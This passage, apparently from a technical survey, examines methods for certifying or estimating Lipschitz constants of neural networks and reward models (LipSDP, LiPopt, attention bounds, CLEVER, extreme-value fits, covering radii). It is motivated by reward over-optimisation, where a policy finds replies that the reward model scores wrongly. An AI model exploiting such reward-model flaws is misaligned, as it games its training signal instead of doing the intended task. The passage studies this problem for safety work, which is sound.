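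This example undermines one of the paper's claims about tightness. Fazlyab and colleagues compare LipSDP's bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. On networks trained to read handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), the two were close, and they conclude that LipSDP's bounds nearly match the true constants. For g, however, the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. The norm is a valid lower bound on the true constant if some input activates every unit at once. Otherwise it is only a lower bound on what LipSDP can return. Their comparison therefore shows that LipSDP gets close to the best bound this kind of proof allows, but the true constants may be smaller.

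A faster version of LipSDP uses one multiplier for a whole layer and gives looser bounds. The paper's most accurate version adds constraints that link pairs of units, but the lemma behind it is false for ReLU. Suppose one unit's input goes from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to 0. The inputs change by 1 and 2, and the outputs by 1 and 0. The lemma requires (1 − 2)(1 − 0) to be at least (1 − 0)², but the left side is −1 and the right side is 1. Bounds from this version therefore aren't certificates. The other two versions don't use these constraints, so their bounds remain valid.

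With one multiplier per unit, LipSDP took 5 seconds on a network with a single layer of 500 hidden units and 12 minutes on one with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also computed a bound for a 500-layer network with 100 units per layer in about 12 minutes, by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. Each cut reintroduces the looseness of the product bound.

They also found that training digit classifiers to resist small changes in their input lowered the certified constants, but when they trained more strongly for this, accuracy fell along with the constants.

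### Polynomial bounds

Another approach is to bound the gradient, which in a network with a single output is a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the activations. Each slope lies between 0 and 1. Latorre and colleagues treat the slopes as free variables and bound the largest gradient over all values the slopes can take. Their proof assumes a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU, but the two small networks still illustrate the idea. For |x| the gradient is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two units, and its size can't exceed 1. For g it is s₁ + s₂, which can reach 2 because the method allows both slopes to be 1 at once.

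In general the gradient's size is the maximum of a polynomial p. To prove that p never exceeds a number t, LiPopt writes t − p as a sum of products of factors xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, with non-negative coefficients, where the xᵢ are the variables of p. Each product is non-negative when the variables lie between 0 and 1, so t − p is too. Finding the smallest t for which this works is a linear program.

Allowing products of higher degree tightens the bound, but the programs grow fast. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 units, the general form has about 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. LiPopt keeps the programs manageable by exploiting missing connections, so it works best on networks with most of their weights removed.

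Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, add the information that LiPopt leaves out. If z is the input of a ReLU and s its slope, they require

s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)z ≥ 0.

The first condition makes the slope 0 or 1, and the second makes it 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. For g, the two slopes can no longer both be 1, so the largest gradient is 1, the correct value. The full problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Chen and colleagues solve semidefinite relaxations of it, which can give a higher number.

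They tested the methods on random networks. On a fully connected network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, their bound was 2.68. LiPopt's was 4.68 at degree 3, and it ran out of memory at degree 4. The steepest slope they found by sampling, which is a lower bound on L_m, was 1.86. On a fully connected network with two small hidden layers, their bound was 2.05 and the steepest sampled slope was 0.62, so the bound may be more than three times too high.

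Both polynomial methods can also restrict the inputs to a region, and Latorre and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to do this with LipSDP. This suits a trusted set, where only slopes near the data matter. But the gain can be modest. On a trained digit classifier, restricting the inputs to a small neighbourhood of one point lowered Chen and colleagues' bound only from 14.56 to 12.70. Their proof also requires the region to be convex, so if a trusted set consists of separate balls, the computation has to cover a larger convex region that contains them all.

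### Layer-by-layer certificates and the limits of scale

When Fazlyab and colleagues split a network into pieces, they pass only one number from each piece to the next, the factor by which a change may have grown. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) uses a matrix instead, which allows for different growth in different directions. Each layer has its own small condition. The change leaving the layer, measured with that layer's matrix, must be no larger than the change entering it, measured with the previous layer's matrix. Chaining these conditions from input to output gives a bound for the whole network.

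Pauli and colleagues prove that working layer by layer gives the same bound as LipSDP on fully connected networks. The layer-by-layer method was slower than LipSDP on networks of up to eight layers and faster on deeper ones.

The table sets out results on trained digit classifiers. The lower bounds come from slopes that the researchers found at particular inputs.

| Method | Network | Distance between inputs | Lower bound | Certified upper bound | Product bound | Solver time |
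|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiPopt, degree 4 (Latorre and colleagues) | Hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, 95% of weights removed | Largest coordinate difference | 84.2 | 88.3 | 691.5 | Not given |
| Polynomial with exact ReLU slopes (Chen and colleagues) | 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 units | Largest coordinate difference | 9.69 | 14.56 | Not given | 12,246 (presumably seconds, about 3.4 hours) |
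| Layer by layer (Pauli and colleagues) | 18 layers with skip connections, 64 units wide | Euclidean | 13.32 | 13.64 | 25.97 | 229 seconds |

The bounds are best compared within each row because the networks and distances differ between rows. The first method determines L_m to within 5 per cent and the last to within 3 per cent. The product bound is about eight times the lower bound in the first row and about twice the lower bound in the last. A good certificate can therefore be nearly exact on a real trained network. However, the first network had had most of its weights removed, and Pauli and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty on large weights to keep its Lipschitz constant low.

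All of these networks are tiny by the standards of language models. Chen and colleagues' classifier has about 400,000 weights, while the reward models in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. On a notebook computer with 32 GB of memory, Pauli and colleagues ran out of memory on two convolutional image classifiers of seven and eight layers, and had to split the classifiers. Larger computers would help only a little, because LipSDP took 140 times as long when the hidden layer had six times as many units. Pauli and colleagues handle many types of layer, but not attention, the central component of language models.

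### Attention

A language reward model is normally a transformer, which represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one per token, and updates them through a stack of layers. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, up to linear maps. The weights come from dot products between the vectors, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1.

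Kim and colleagues prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Their simplest case has one number per token, and token i gives token j a weight proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a fixed parameter. If xᵢ = 0, all N tokens get equal weight, and the output for token i is their average. A small change in xᵢ shifts weight towards the tokens on one side, and the output moves at the rate

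a × (variance of the token values) + 1/N.

With a = 1, this slope is 67 for the three tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. Since the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, no finite constant bounds the slope for all inputs, and the product bound for a transformer has an infinite factor. Kim and colleagues propose a variant of attention that uses distances instead of dot products and has a finite constant, but their bound doesn't apply to a reward model that uses ordinary attention.

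Real transformers avoid the infinite case because normalisation layers rescale each token's vector before attention uses it. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the length of the rescaled vectors then has a limit r that depends only on the network's parameters. For a sequence of n such vectors, they prove that the Lipschitz constant of attention is at most a fixed multiple of √n. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, give the bound for a single attention head (one set of attention weights) as

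√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where V is the matrix that transforms the vectors before averaging and A is the matrix inside the dot products. If both norms are 1 and r = 10, the bound is about 3,500 for 100 tokens and 11,000 for 1,000 tokens.

Castin and colleagues show that the constant can grow with √n up to a certain sequence length, so this growth in the bound is not just looseness in the proof. For longer sequences there is a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with r². With the same norms and r = 10, it exceeds 10⁸⁹.

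Even the smaller figure of 11,000 gives about 10⁹⁷ when multiplied across 24 attention layers, before counting the rest of the network. Normalisation increases the bound further because it stretches short vectors to full length, so two tiny opposite vectors can become two long opposite ones. Implementations commonly add a small constant such as 10⁻⁶ to the average squared entry before taking the square root and dividing by it, which keeps the slope finite but allows it to reach 1,000. A bound this large is useless for a reward model whose scores differ by a few units. The true constant of the whole transformer is probably far lower, but none of the certificates described here can establish that.

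Castin and colleagues also computed the slope of attention layers inside two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on ordinary text, and found that it grew roughly as the fourth root of the text's length n. A text 16 times as long had about twice the slope, whereas the worst-case rate of √n would give four times. They then constructed inputs for the same layers on which the slope grew as √n. These inputs were vectors fed directly to attention, so there may be no text that produces them. Even so, they show that slopes measured on ordinary text can understate how large an attention layer's slope can get, and an optimiser may find inputs unlike ordinary text.

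These bounds are also hard to apply to replies because they compare sequences of the same length, position by position. Replacing one word changes one or a few vectors, but inserting a word near the start shifts every later token by one place, so the two sequences can be far apart even if the texts mean nearly the same thing.

### The linear head

Reward models typically end in a linear head, which takes a vector of features z from the transformer and returns the score w·z + c. We can compute the head's Lipschitz constant exactly. In Euclidean distance, it is the length of w, so if w has length 3, two replies whose features are 0.2 apart can differ by at most 0.6 in score. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference instead, the constant is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

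This makes it appealing to define a trusted set in feature space, where L_m is known regardless of the transformer's size. But bounding how far the features can move when the text changes requires a bound on the whole transformer, whose constants are enormous. Treating the features as the inputs avoids this, but the error bound then depends on how fast the true reward varies with features that were learned to predict labels.

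### A certificate for the model alone

These methods use no information about the true reward, so even with an exact value of L_m, bounding the error's Lipschitz constant requires an assumption about the true reward's Lipschitz constant.

A small certified Lipschitz constant can prove that a reward model is wrong. If inserting "not" into medical advice lowers the true reward by 4 units, and a certificate shows that the model's score can change by at most 1, the model misjudges at least one of the two versions by 1.5 or more.

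## Estimating the constant from sampled slopes

The true reward has no weights to analyse, so an estimate of its Lipschitz constant, or of the error's, has to come from data. The basic measurement is the slope between two inputs u and v:

slope(u, v) = |f(u) − f(v)| / (distance between u and v).

Measuring slopes only requires evaluating the function, so it also works for networks too large for weight-based certificates. But a guarantee requires an upper bound on the slope over a whole region, and a sample contains only some of the slopes.

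### The largest observed slope

The simplest estimator evaluates the function at a set of points and takes the largest slope between any two of them. By definition, no slope in the domain exceeds the Lipschitz constant L, so without noise the estimate can't exceed L. Adding points can raise the estimate but never lower it.

An estimate from sampled slopes can be far too low. Suppose an error function on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero except between 0.62 and 0.64, where it rises linearly to 0.5 at the midpoint and falls linearly back to zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 50. Eleven evenly spaced checks from 0 to 1 all return zero, so the estimate is 0. Twenty random checks all miss the spike with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. In ten dimensions, a bump of radius 0.1 inside a unit cube takes up less than a billionth of the volume, and a billion random points would all miss it with probability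 77 per cent.

Multiplying the largest slope by a safety factor does not always give a valid bound. In the spike example, the estimate is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, reject this method because earlier work proved such estimates unreliable even for globally Lipschitz functions.

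### Extrapolating from batches of slopes

A more careful approach uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It takes the largest slope from each of many batches of random slopes and estimates the upper limit of these maxima from their distribution.

Suppose slopes are spread evenly between 0 and L. The largest of n independent slopes is below w with probability (w/L)ⁿ, which for large n is close to e^(−n(L−w)/L). With L = 1 and n = 100, the batch maxima average 0.99 and crowd together just below 1. The general form of this distribution is the reverse Weibull:

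P(maximum ≤ w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ, and 1 for w ≥ γ.

Here γ is the upper endpoint, α sets the spread and β sets the shape. In the example, γ = L, α = L/n and β = 1. Fitting the curve to the observed maxima gives an estimate of γ, which is used as the estimate of L. This estimate may be larger than every slope in the sample.

The justification is the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem. If suitably rescaled maxima converge to a distribution as the batches grow, and that distribution isn't a single fixed value, it is a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint, but a finite Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a reverse Weibull limit. For example, if the probability of sampling a slope within s of L shrinks like e^(−1/s) as s approaches 0, the rescaled maxima converge to a Gumbel distribution even though no slope exceeds L.

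### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the method to image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image must change before the classifier's predicted class changes. Let g be the classifier's score for the predicted class minus its score for some other class. If g has Lipschitz constant L within radius R of the image, no change smaller than both g/L and R can make the other class score higher. CLEVER replaces the unknown L with an estimated endpoint.

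In 1996, Wood and Zhang fitted slopes between pairs of points for functions of one variable. Weng and colleagues later sampled gradient norms instead, which can be computed by backpropagation. For each image, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a radius of R = 5. One batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, so 500 batches would take about 74 minutes. However, 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

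Gradients matter because in many dimensions a random pair of points rarely lines up with the steepest direction. A linear function in 4,096 dimensions with slope 1 in its steepest direction has a gradient norm of 1 everywhere, so a single gradient gives the exact constant. The slope between two points is the cosine of the angle between their difference and the gradient. For points drawn from a symmetric normal distribution, this is typically about 1/64, and the largest of a million such slopes is only about 0.08. On one digit classifier, Weng and colleagues found that an attack (a search for the smallest change that fools the classifier) needed an average Euclidean change of 2.4, while CLEVER's average score was 1.3. The estimator based on pairs gave 9.9 because it badly underestimated the slopes.

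Depending on the network and the target class, between 93 and 100 per cent of the reverse Weibull fits passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 0.05 level. This test compares the fitted curve with the observed maxima. It is lenient here because the curve was fitted to those same maxima, and it gives no information about slopes that were not in any batch.

The theory also doesn't fit ReLU networks well. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, because the units divide the input space into regions with a constant gradient in each. In very large batches, the maximum then almost always equals the largest of these values, and the theorem's limiting curves don't apply. Batches that large may be unrealistic, since a layer of 500 units with 784 inputs can create up to 2⁵⁰⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

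Attacks offer a more direct check. If an attack fools the classifier with a change smaller than the CLEVER score, g has fallen to zero over that distance, so its slope must be steeper than the estimated L somewhere along the way. With Euclidean distance, this happened on 15 to 25 per cent of images for Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and on at most 4 per cent for the two other large networks. Weng and colleagues note that the gaps were fairly small in these cases. Still, a targeted search found a steeper slope than the extrapolation from half a million random points had predicted. The estimate may also have been too low on the other images, since a better attack might have succeeded with a smaller change.

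When gradients are available, one can search for steep places instead of sampling slopes. Luo and colleagues use gradient-based optimisation to maximise a function's slope, and they check their formulas for activation functions with it. The result is still a lower bound on the constant, because the search may stop at a local maximum.

### Adding a confidence term

Knuth and colleagues estimate the constant of a robot model's error. They don't know the true dynamics and so can't compute the error's gradient, which means they have to use pairs. Their Algorithm 1 has four steps:

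1. Draw a batch of random pairs from the domain, keep the largest slope, and repeat for many batches.
2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and record the estimated endpoint γ̂ and its standard error ξ.
3. Test the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 0.05 level, and report failure if the test rejects it.
4. Otherwise return γ̂ + zξ, where a standard normal variable stays below z with the chosen probability ρ.

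With γ̂ = 2 and ξ = 0.1, the returned constant is 2.16 for ρ = 0.95 and 2.31 for ρ = 0.999. The term added to γ̂ covers uncertainty in fitting the endpoint. It can't account for a steep region that no batch sampled, because such a region affects neither γ̂ nor ξ. If a steep region makes up one ten-millionth of the domain, 500 batches of 1,024 random points miss it entirely with probability 95 per cent. The sampled slopes can then pass the test and give a small standard error even though the estimated endpoint is wrong.

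Knuth and colleagues state that the probability ρ is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. They state no bound on how far the real probability may fall below ρ for a finite batch. They also require independent, identically distributed samples from the domain, which they collect separately from the training data. The training data can come from any source.

Two features of the full method weaken the stated probability further. The robot's safety depends on three estimated constants, and Knuth and colleagues multiply the probabilities, so ρ = 0.95 gives 0.86 for all three. Multiplying assumes that the estimates fail independently, but without that assumption the figure is still 0.85. They also use the estimate itself to choose the domain. Their Algorithm 2 proposes a radius for the balls around the data, estimates L, and tries a larger radius if the resulting error bound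 is too big for that radius. It stops when the bound is smaller than the radius and L is below 1. This rule favours domains where the estimate happened to be low, and a confidence level for a single estimate doesn't account for that selection.

### The staircase objection

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each input up to the next of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, easily fooled classifier. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so randomly sampled points almost surely have zero gradient. CLEVER therefore treats the classifier as constant and gives it the best possible score.

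CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase with jumps lacks, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction δ of each step, their slope is 1/δ, and a random point on a one-dimensional staircase lands on a ramp with probability δ. A smaller δ therefore makes the ramps both steeper and harder to find by sampling. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the slope is a billion, but 512,000 random points would all miss the ramps more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

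Goodfellow adds that flat gradients can arise unintentionally. Sigmoid units deep in their flat range can have gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. CLEVER then returns a good score without a warning, so the user can't tell a robust network from a failed measurement.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can apply it when computing the network's output but treat it as the identity when computing gradients, so that the gradients come from the underlying classifier. Weng, Zhang and colleagues also argued that using raw class scores avoids the worst saturation, and that sampling many random points helps escape small areas of misleading gradients.

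They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier, adding a layer that either coarsened the input's colours or applied JPEG compression. Hidden gradients would have raised the scores, but with the correction, the average scores were 19 to 28 per cent lower than for the unmodified network, so the added layers had not created false robustness.

The reply handles a flat layer that the designer knows about by measuring the classifier without that layer, which is a different function. It offers no way to find narrow steep regions that training produced by accident, so the score remains an estimate of the change needed to fool the network rather than a lower bound on it. Developers of reward models can compute gradients for their own model, but the true reward may be a step function whose steps nobody can remove, as with the all-or-nothing reward for proofs.

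Weng and colleagues also tried a version that uses the exact gradient at the starting image and samples only the curvature around it. If b is the gradient norm there and a is the largest curvature within the radius, g can fall by at most b × distance + a × distance²/2. Neither version was consistently better; the curvature version gave higher scores on 82 per cent of images when the target was the classifier's second choice, but on only 24 per cent when the target was random. The largest curvature, like the largest slope, may occur at a point that was not sampled.

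### Smoothing the slopes or rounding them up

Chakrabarty and colleagues want safe starting controllers for machines whose dynamics are partly unknown. An overestimate of L is safe for this purpose, because a controller that their method certifies with too large a constant is also valid for the true one. They compute the slopes between all pairs of data points and fit a smooth density to them by kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed slope with a small bump and adds up the bumps. Their estimate of L is the largest slope at which the density exceeds a small threshold. Because the bumps have width, this estimate is usually somewhat above the largest observed slope.

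They tested the method on five functions of one variable, with 100 runs for each setting. Every estimate was above the true constant. For a test function with constant 8.38, the average estimate was 8.97 from 100 points and 8.51 from 500, with the threshold at 0.01. The theorem is weaker than these results. For a twice-differentiable function whose steepest place lies among the sampled inputs, it says that n random points include a pair with slope at least

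(1 − δ)L − Cδ

with probability at least 1 − 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where d is the number of input dimensions and C and κ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. This shows that the sampled slopes approach L from below. It doesn't show that the smoothed estimate exceeds L. The exponent also makes the sample size explode. At δ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the required n by 100, apart from any change in κ. If every sample misses the spike, as in the earlier example, the smoothing produces an estimate slightly above zero instead of 50.

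Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, obtain a guarantee for finite samples by rounding up the largest observed slope. Their algorithm, AdaLIPO, searches for the maximum of an unknown function and estimates L as it runs. It fixes a grid of possible constants in advance, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses the smallest one that is at least as large as every observed slope. If the true constant is 3, the estimate becomes 4 as soon as one pair has a slope above 2. A coarser grid makes the estimate more likely to reach the right grid value, but it can overstate the constant by more.

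Let Γ be the probability that a random pair has a slope above the grid value just below the correct one (2 in this example). An even number t of independent random points contains t/2 separate pairs, and the estimate can be too low only if all of them miss. So without noise, the estimate is a valid upper bound with probability at least

1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2).

With Γ = 0.01 and 1,000 points, the guarantee is 99.3 per cent. With Γ = 0.000001, it is 0.05 per cent. For the spike with constant 50, a grid of powers of two gives Γ of about 0.0004, so reaching 95 per cent takes about 16,000 points. But calculating Γ required knowing the spike's location and steepness, so a developer who doesn't know the function can't tell which of these guarantees applies.

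Γ shrinks quickly as dimension grows. Malherbe and Vayatis show that the slope between two random points in a d-dimensional unit cube exceeds a fraction q of the constant with probability at most 5e^(−cdq²), where c is a fixed positive number. They conclude that the number of points needed to estimate the constant grows exponentially with dimension. In the example of the linear function on 4,096 dimensions, a pair of points drawn from the normal distribution has a slope above half the constant with probability below 10⁻²⁵⁰, even though the function has no narrow spikes.

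### Slopes of the reward model and slopes of its error

A developer can measure the reward model's own slopes without any labels. Half a million gradient evaluations, as in CLEVER, cost only computing time. The slope of the error also depends on how the true reward changes, so it needs human labels for both replies in each pair. If a and b are two replies to the same prompt, the slope is

|(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))| / (distance between a and b).

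Human comparisons of a and b directly measure the required difference in true reward. Suppose the model scores a higher than b by 0.5, but 73 of 100 people prefer b, which implies that b is better by about 1. The error then changes by 1.5 between the two replies. If the distance between the replies is 0.5, the slope is 3. At 100 votes per pair, half a million pairs would need about 50 million votes.

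Noise makes the constant expensive to estimate and biases the estimate upward. When two replies are equally good, the reward difference estimated from 100 votes has a standard error of 0.2. Dividing this by the distance between the replies gives the standard error of the slope. Taking the maximum over many pairs then selects slopes that are large by chance. The following table assumes 1,000 separate pairs of equally good replies that the model also scores equally, so the true slope is zero for every pair.

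| Distance between replies | Standard error of each slope | Typical largest slope among 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 70 |

Reducing the typical largest slope at distance 0.1 to 0.5 would take about 18,000 votes per pair, and that number grows a hundredfold for each tenfold drop in distance. Using only distant pairs avoids most of the noise but also averages out steep regions. Two replies distance 1 apart on either side of the spike have the same error, and a pair that far apart with one reply at the peak has a slope of only 0.5 instead of 50.

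Noise can make the largest measured slope too high, missed regions can make it too low, and the developer may not know which effect is larger. Extreme-value fitting doesn't separate the two effects. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the maxima of noisy slopes at a fixed distance approach a Gumbel distribution. A reverse Weibull with a large shape parameter closely resembles a Gumbel, so a noisy sample may pass the goodness-of-fit test and produce an endpoint that mostly reflects the noise.

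Choosing where to sample from is also difficult. The extreme-value guarantee applies to the domain from which the pairs are drawn. Replies written by the initial policy are independent samples from that policy's distribution, so the estimate may be uninformative about replies that the policy almost never writes but an optimiser might find. Sampling random points in embedding space covers a region more evenly, but most of these points may not correspond to any text, in which case people can't label them. Replies that the optimiser produces during training are more relevant, but they depend on earlier scores and so aren't independent samples from a fixed domain.

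In a gold-reward experiment, the experimenter can compute the error's slopes exactly, but the largest sampled slope is still only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the error relative to the gold reward.

### A lower bound that allows for noise

Despite its title, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) constructs a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant from noisy measurements. It assumes normally distributed noise and more than three repeated measurements at every sampled input. For any candidate function, the method adds up the distances between the function and the measured averages, each in units of that average's standard error. The bound is the smallest Lipschitz constant of any function whose total is below a cutoff. The true function's total is below the cutoff with probability 95 per cent, so the bound exceeds the true constant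 at most 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose two replies are 1 apart, and repeated ratings put the model's error at 0 for one and 1 for the other, each with a standard error of 0.2. The measured slope is then 1. With many ratings per reply, the 95 per cent cutoff for a function's total miss across the two averages is about 3.2 standard errors, or 0.63 in units of reward. A function within that cutoff must still differ by at least 0.37 between the two replies. Since the replies are 1 apart, the data support a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.37, which is lower than the measured slope.

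Keslin explains that the same data can't yield an upper bound, because the Lipschitz constant is the largest slope over the entire input space and an unsampled part could be steeper. He suggests that lowering the confidence level would make the bound overestimate the constant more often, and so act as an upper bound in some sense. In the two-reply example, a 50 per cent level raises the bound from 0.37 to 0.70. But the method then guarantees only that the bound exceeds the true constant at most half the time, and it doesn't guarantee any minimum. Keslin also aims to prove that the bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows, but the paper ends after four lemmas without combining them into a theorem.

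Malherbe and Vayatis prove a related limit for optimisation. Suppose we know only that a function has a finite Lipschitz constant. Then for any search method and any number of evaluations, there is such a function on which the method almost certainly misses the maximum by as much as we like. A known upper bound on the constant rules this out, but the bound has to come from a source other than the evaluations.

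Lower bounds are still useful for rejecting a claimed constant. If a developer bases a guarantee on the assumption that the error has L = 2, two replies 0.1 apart whose errors reliably differ by 0.5 prove that assumption false. Because one such pair is enough, the developer can search where steep slopes seem most likely instead of sampling at random.

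## Why average error near the edge of the data understates the worst case

Sampled slopes can't give an upper bound on L, so a developer may instead measure the average error on held-out replies, which is easier. Even when those replies come from near the edge of the data, the average can be low while the error is large somewhere in the same region. A narrow peak in the error adds little to the average. Random data leave wider gaps at a boundary, and a fitted model's error grows faster outside its data than between data points. An optimiser also searches for the same inputs that have little effect on the average.

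### A narrow peak in ten dimensions

Let the inputs fill the unit cube in ten dimensions. Suppose the reward model is exact everywhere except near one point c, where its error is

e(x) = max(0, 0.5 − distance from x to c).

This is a cone of height 0.5 and slope 1, so L = 1. The error is positive only within 0.5 of c.

A ball of radius r in ten dimensions has volume (π⁵/120) × r¹⁰, or about 2.55 × r¹⁰, which is 0.00249 when r = 0.5. If c is the centre of the cube, the ball just fits inside, so the error is positive on about 0.25% of the inputs. The average height of a cone in d dimensions is its full height divided by d + 1, here 0.5/11 = 0.045. The average error over the cube is therefore 0.00249 × 0.045 = 0.00011, while the maximum is 0.5.

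One uniform random input misses the ball with probability 1 − 0.00249 = 0.99751, so 1,000 independent inputs all miss it with probability 0.99751¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. Moving c to the middle of a face leaves half of the ball inside the cube. Moving it to a corner leaves only 1/2¹⁰ of the ball inside, because the corner halves it in each of the ten directions.

| Position of c | Share of the cube with positive error | Average error | Largest error | Chance that 1,000 samples all miss |
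|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.00249 | 0.00011 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Middle of a face | 0.00125 | 0.00006 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Corner | 0.0000024 | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 99.8% |

The average error is about a thousand times lower when the flaw is in the corner than when it is at the centre, although the worst error is the same. A developer comparing the two averages would conclude that the model with the flaw in the corner was better.

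Even a sample that lands inside the cone usually has a small error. In ten dimensions most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so half of the inputs inside the ball are more than 0.467 from c and have an error below 0.034. A sample has an error of at least 0.25 only if it lands within 0.25 of c. Even with the cone at the centre, the chance that any of 1,000 samples does so is 0.24 per cent. Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones more weight, but the root-mean-square error is still only 0.003.

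Higher dimensions make the problem worse. In 20 dimensions a ball of radius 0.5 fills about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube, so 1,000 samples all miss even the centred cone with probability 99.998 per cent.

### Wider gaps at the boundary

The cone has little effect on average error when it is centred at a corner, because a ball centred there contains little of the region and therefore few data points. Having few points nearby also enlarges the covering radius b, and with it the worst-case bound L·b + e. With 1,000 uniform points in the ten-dimensional cube, the median distance to the nearest point is 0.44 from the centre and 0.88 from a given corner. Reducing the corner's median distance to 0.44 would take 1,024 times as many points.

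A smooth boundary has a much weaker effect, and a rough calculation shows why. Take a region of volume 1 with n uniform random data points, and let V be the volume of a ball of radius r. A ball deep inside the region contains nV points on average and is empty with probability about e^(−nV). Ignoring powers of log n, the region has room for about n separate balls of this kind, so some of them are probably empty until nV reaches log n. If the ball's centre lies on the boundary, only half of the ball is inside the region, and the probability that it is empty rises to e^(−nV/2). But the boundary has one dimension fewer, so it has room for only about n^((d−1)/d) balls. Empty ones persist there until

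nV = (2(d − 1)/d) × log n.

The factor 2(d − 1)/d is 1 in two dimensions, so boundary and interior gaps are about equally wide. In three dimensions it is 4/3, and boundary gaps are wider.

Reznikov and Saff (2015) proved in *The Covering Radius of Randomly Distributed Points on a Manifold* that the expected covering radius follows this formula as n grows. In *Random Euclidean coverage from within*, Penrose (2022) obtained the whole limiting distribution. Write R for the covering radius of n uniform points in a region with a smooth boundary and volume (or area) 1. In two dimensions, with P for the length of the boundary,

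probability that nπR² − log n − log log n ≤ x → exp(−e^(−x) − (P/√π) · e^(−x/2)).

In three dimensions, with S for the surface area,

probability that nπR³ − log n − 2 log log n ≤ x → exp(−(π^(5/3)/16) · S · e^(−2x/3)).

The first formula has one term for the interior and one for the boundary because the point farthest from the data could be in either place. For a disc, P/√π equals 2, and the formula implies that the farthest point lies on the boundary about 76 per cent of the time in the limit. The second formula has only a boundary term because, in three or more dimensions, the probability that the farthest point lies on the boundary tends to 1.

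That doesn't make the boundary gaps much wider. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so in the limit the covering radius is only (2(d − 1)/d)^(1/d) times the width of interior gaps. The excess is 10 per cent in three dimensions, peaks at 11 per cent in four, and falls to 6 per cent in ten and below 1 per cent in a hundred. It can be somewhat larger at moderate n. For a three-dimensional ball of volume 1 with 1,000 points, Penrose's limits give a median covering radius of about 0.158, compared with 0.138 for the interior alone. So for uniform data and a smooth boundary, geometry adds little to the worst-case bound.

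#### Corners and thinning data

Sharp edges and corners increase the covering radius more. For the unit cube, Reznikov and Saff prove that the factor on volume is 2^(d−1)/d. In ten dimensions, this makes the covering radius 48 per cent larger than the interior gaps, and the ratio of the two approaches 2 as the dimension grows. For a three-dimensional solid whose sharpest edge has an angle of 30 degrees, the covering radius is 59 per cent larger than the interior gaps, and Penrose shows that the point farthest from the data is then likely to lie on that edge.

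These are limits for very large samples, and in high dimensions a realistic sample can be far from the limit. For 1,000 points in the ten-dimensional unit cube, Reznikov and Saff's formula gives a covering radius of 0.82. But a ball of radius 1 around a corner covers only 0.249 per cent of the cube, so all 1,000 points miss it 8 per cent of the time. The cube has 1,024 corners, so on average about 85 of them have no data point within distance 1, and the real covering radius is almost certainly above 1. The formula's value is too low because the limit treats the number of corners as negligible compared with the number of data points.

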